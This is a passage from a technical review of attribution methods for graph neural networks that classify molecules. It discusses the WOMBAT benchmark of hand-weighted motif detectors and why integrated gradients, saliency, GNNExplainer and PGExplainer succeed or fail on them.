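| Contains phosphorus | 4.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Contains a halogen | 6.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Contains indole, two fused rings | 31.3% | 83.8% | 98.2% |
| Contains a pattern that disrupts drug screening | 34.1% | 76.1% | 91.9% |
| Has more than four rings | 64.0% | 82.8% | 99.5% |
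| Has a ring of more than six atoms | 27.1% | 64.5% | 70.0% |

The first two rules usually depend on a single atom, so they should expose a method that moves credit to neighbouring atoms. For the last rule, neither network is accurate enough for us to assume that it detects large rings, so an explanation that misses the ring may be correct.

The benchmark also includes molecules without the pattern. If a molecule contains no boron, no atom is special, and a good method should score all of them about equally. Proszewska and colleagues test this with a standard rule for outliers. A method fails if any score is below the lower quartile or above the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the range between them. For example, it fails if most atoms score between 0.10 and 0.14 and one scores 0.50. The rule detects a few false peaks but not a large false region. If half the atoms score 0 and half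 score 1, the quartiles are 0 and 1, so no score counts as an outlier and the method passes.

Proszewska and colleagues expected gradient methods to rank a pattern well when it is present but to produce false peaks when it is absent. They conclude from their experiments that existing methods have clear limitations on molecules. They also argue that plausibility and faithfulness should coincide on these tasks once an explanation recovers the correct rule. This argument depends on the network having learned that rule, which even 99.9% accuracy doesn't guarantee.

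### Networks with weights set by hand

In October 2026, Matuszek and colleagues introduced WOMBAT, which has 14 networks whose weights were set by hand so that each detects one chemical motif. A shortcut learned in training therefore can't be the reason an explanation marks the wrong atoms.

A message from atom i to atom j is a product of three factors:

ReLU(xᵢ·W_from) × ReLU(xⱼ·W_to) × ReLU(eᵢⱼ·W_edge)

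Here xᵢ and xⱼ record each atom's element and number of hydrogens, and eᵢⱼ records the type of bond. The message is positive only if the sender, the receiver and the bond all have the required type. The network sums each atom's incoming messages, adds a bias of zero or less, and applies a ReLU. With a bias of 0, for example, the output is positive if the atom has at least one such neighbour, while a bias of −1 raises the requirement to at least two.

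The simplest detector is for an aldehyde group, which is a carbon with one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to another atom. It needs one layer with two features. At a carbon with one hydrogen, feature A is positive if the carbon has the double bond, and feature B is positive if it has the single bond. The molecule contains an aldehyde group if both features are positive at the same atom.

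The readout has to check this for all atoms, and Matuszek and colleagues built two versions. Let pᵥ be the product of the final features of atom v, which is positive only if all of them are:

- Readout 1 is the largest pᵥ in the molecule.
- Readout 2 is ReLU(1 − Π ReLU(1 − pᵥ)), where Π multiplies over all atoms.

With readout 2, if any atom has a pᵥ of at least 1, one of the factors is zero and the output is 1. If every pᵥ is 0, all the factors are 1 and the output is 0.

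Readout 1 passes the gradient only to the atom with the largest value, so if a molecule contains the motif twice, one copy gets no credit. Readout 2 saturates at 1 whenever the motif is present, so the gradient is zero for every atom.

Integrated gradients can still recover the credit. Acetaldehyde, for example, has one aldehyde group. If all its inputs are scaled by α, A and B both become α³, because each message has three factors, and readout 2 outputs α⁶. This output rises from 0 at α = 0 to 0.53 at α = 0.9 and 1 at α = 1, and its slope stays positive up to α = 1.

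The zero baseline also suits these networks unusually well. An atom with all its features at zero neither sends nor receives messages, so zeroing its features has the same effect as removing it. This avoids a problem in ordinary graph networks, where the atom would remain as an empty neighbour.

Matuszek and colleagues tested each network on more than five million molecules without the motif, including many that resembled it, and on all available molecules with it, up to five million. They found no errors.

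### Scores on the hand-built networks

The first two columns of the table give the AUC for ranking motif atoms above other atoms, averaged over the 14 motifs. The last column is for another network, which has a more conventional design and detects fluorine and a carbonyl group together. A random ranking would have an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Conventional network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
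| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.708 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.649 |
| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 | 0.788 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 | 0.708 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.656 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0.708 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.500 |

Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from random orders of the input features. Both this method and SubgraphX are slow, so they were tested on at most 100 molecules with each motif. SubgraphX only marks atoms as inside or outside its subgraph, so it can't rank the atoms within either group.

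GNNExplainer and PGExplainer scored exactly 0.500 on 13 of the 14 motifs and did well only on the aldehyde. On the molecules without a motif, PGExplainer produced one outlier in 140,000, and the other methods tested produced none. A method that gives every atom the same score always passes this test, so passing it is not evidence that GNNExplainer or PGExplainer works.

PGExplainer's problem comes from scoring each edge by the final features of the two atoms it joins. In these networks, the evidence collects at a few atoms, and most others end with all their features at zero. If an edge inside the motif and an edge outside it both join two atoms whose features are all zero, PGExplainer has to give them the same score.

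Even on the aldehyde, PGExplainer learned the shortcut of marking edges by feature A alone, because A nearly always occurs with feature B. It therefore failed on molecules containing a formyl anion, which has A but not B. When Matuszek and colleagues rewrote the detector so that a single final feature indicates the motif, PGExplainer ranked the atoms perfectly every time.

GNNExplainer failed on a single molecule with one of the simplest motifs under all 50,000 combinations of settings tried. A likely reason is that its edge weights start near 0.5. A detector that requires two neighbours then computes 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the ReLU is off and the search has no gradient to follow. The aldehyde detector has no such threshold, which would explain why GNNExplainer succeeded there. The paper doesn't test this explanation. Trained networks may have less abrupt thresholds, so the failure may be less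 common in practice.

### Credit for a methyl group that makes no difference

With readout 2, integrated gradients ranked every motif atom above every non-motif atom in at least 99% of molecules for 12 of the 14 motifs. The main exception was an ester linked to a nitrogen that carries two ethyl groups, where it did so in 964 of 1,137 molecules, or about 85%. The average AUC for this motif was still 0.992 over all molecules, and about 0.95 over those with a ranking mistake.

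In the example that Matuszek and colleagues analyse, the nitrogen has a fourth carbon neighbour, a methyl group outside the motif. The network has separate circuits for nitrogens with three and with four carbon neighbours, because a single circuit could produce false positives. The four-carbon circuit begins with a feature that adds up four messages and has a bias of −3. When integrated gradients scales the inputs by α, the feature becomes

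ReLU(4α³ − 3)

This feature is 0 at α = 0.9, 0.43 at 0.95 and 1 at the full input. Once α passes about 0.91, a small increase in any of the four carbons, including the methyl carbon, raises the feature. The effect passes through three more layers and reaches the output for α between about 0.96 and 1. At α = 1 the output is saturated and the gradient is zero again, but integrated gradients also sums the gradients at smaller α, so the methyl carbon ends up with more credit than some atoms in the motif.

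Removing the methyl group entirely wouldn't change the prediction, because the three-carbon circuit would then produce the same output. The output falls to 0 only when the methyl carbon is partly present, which switches off the three-carbon circuit without fully activating the other. No molecule has a partly present carbon atom, so the credit comes from inputs that never occur.

Exact Shapley values for whole atoms would assign zero to the methyl carbon, because they compare only molecules with and without it. Shapley sampling, which estimates these values, was perfect on only 60 of 100 molecules with this motif, though more samples improved the results on larger motifs.

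Matuszek and colleagues then exploited the cause of this failure to build a network where the failure is much worse. They added layers to the aldehyde detector that pass its features along unchanged, but only through messages that also depend on neighbouring atoms. The predictions for real molecules stayed the same, but integrated gradients now ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of molecules. The average AUC was still 0.97.

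This doesn't violate implementation invariance, because the two aldehyde detectors agree on real molecules but not on the scaled inputs along the path. The axiom offers less protection than it seems to when the real inputs are discrete.

### Why WOMBAT is not a ranking

Matuszek and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to rank explainers. They built it to find out why a method fails on a particular network, and it can't show how often trained networks cause the same failure. Its motifs also leave out rings, which are common in drug molecules.

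The table's results for the conventional network are a good reason to take the warning seriously. Saliency has the highest AUC there, and integrated gradients and GNNExplainer have the same AUC as each other. But saliency ranked the atoms perfectly in only 3 of 9,999 molecules, and the other methods did so in none.

One cause is the baseline, because this network represents oxygen by a list of zeros and an oxygen atom therefore looks the same as a missing one. As a result, integrated gradients, Shapley sampling and gradient times input give no credit to the oxygen in the carbonyl group. SubgraphX has a different problem. Its explanations must be connected, but fluorine and the carbonyl group can be at opposite ends of the molecule.

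### Do image methods fail on graphs?

These tests make it hard to maintain the general claim that explanation methods developed for image networks fail on graphs. CAM and integrated gradients found known chemical groups in trained networks, and edge gradients were among the best methods for detecting planted motifs. On WOMBAT's main networks, integrated gradients did far better than the two best-known methods designed for graphs. Saliency failed completely with readout 2, but the cause was saturation, which also affects image networks.

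It doesn't follow that image methods are better either, because Chaszczewicz describes several comparisons that contradict each other. In one study, SubgraphX did best on artificial graphs from one generator, but gradient methods did best on three real datasets. *GraphFramEx* found simple saliency best overall on ten real datasets without known explanations and included a guide to choosing a method, but the best method on a new dataset was one the guide never recommended. SubgraphX also did best in the fidelity comparison in the survey by Yuan and colleagues.

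WOMBAT's conventional network shows one failure that comes from graph structure. The network counts fluorine only if it is attached to another atom, because it detects fluorine by the message that the neighbour receives. The neighbour's element makes no difference, so changing its features has no effect on the output, but deleting the neighbour would leave no atom to receive the message. Saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley sampling consistently failed to credit the neighbour properly. Matuszek and colleagues suggest that masking connections instead of features might help, but GNNExplainer, which can mask both, also missed the neighbour.
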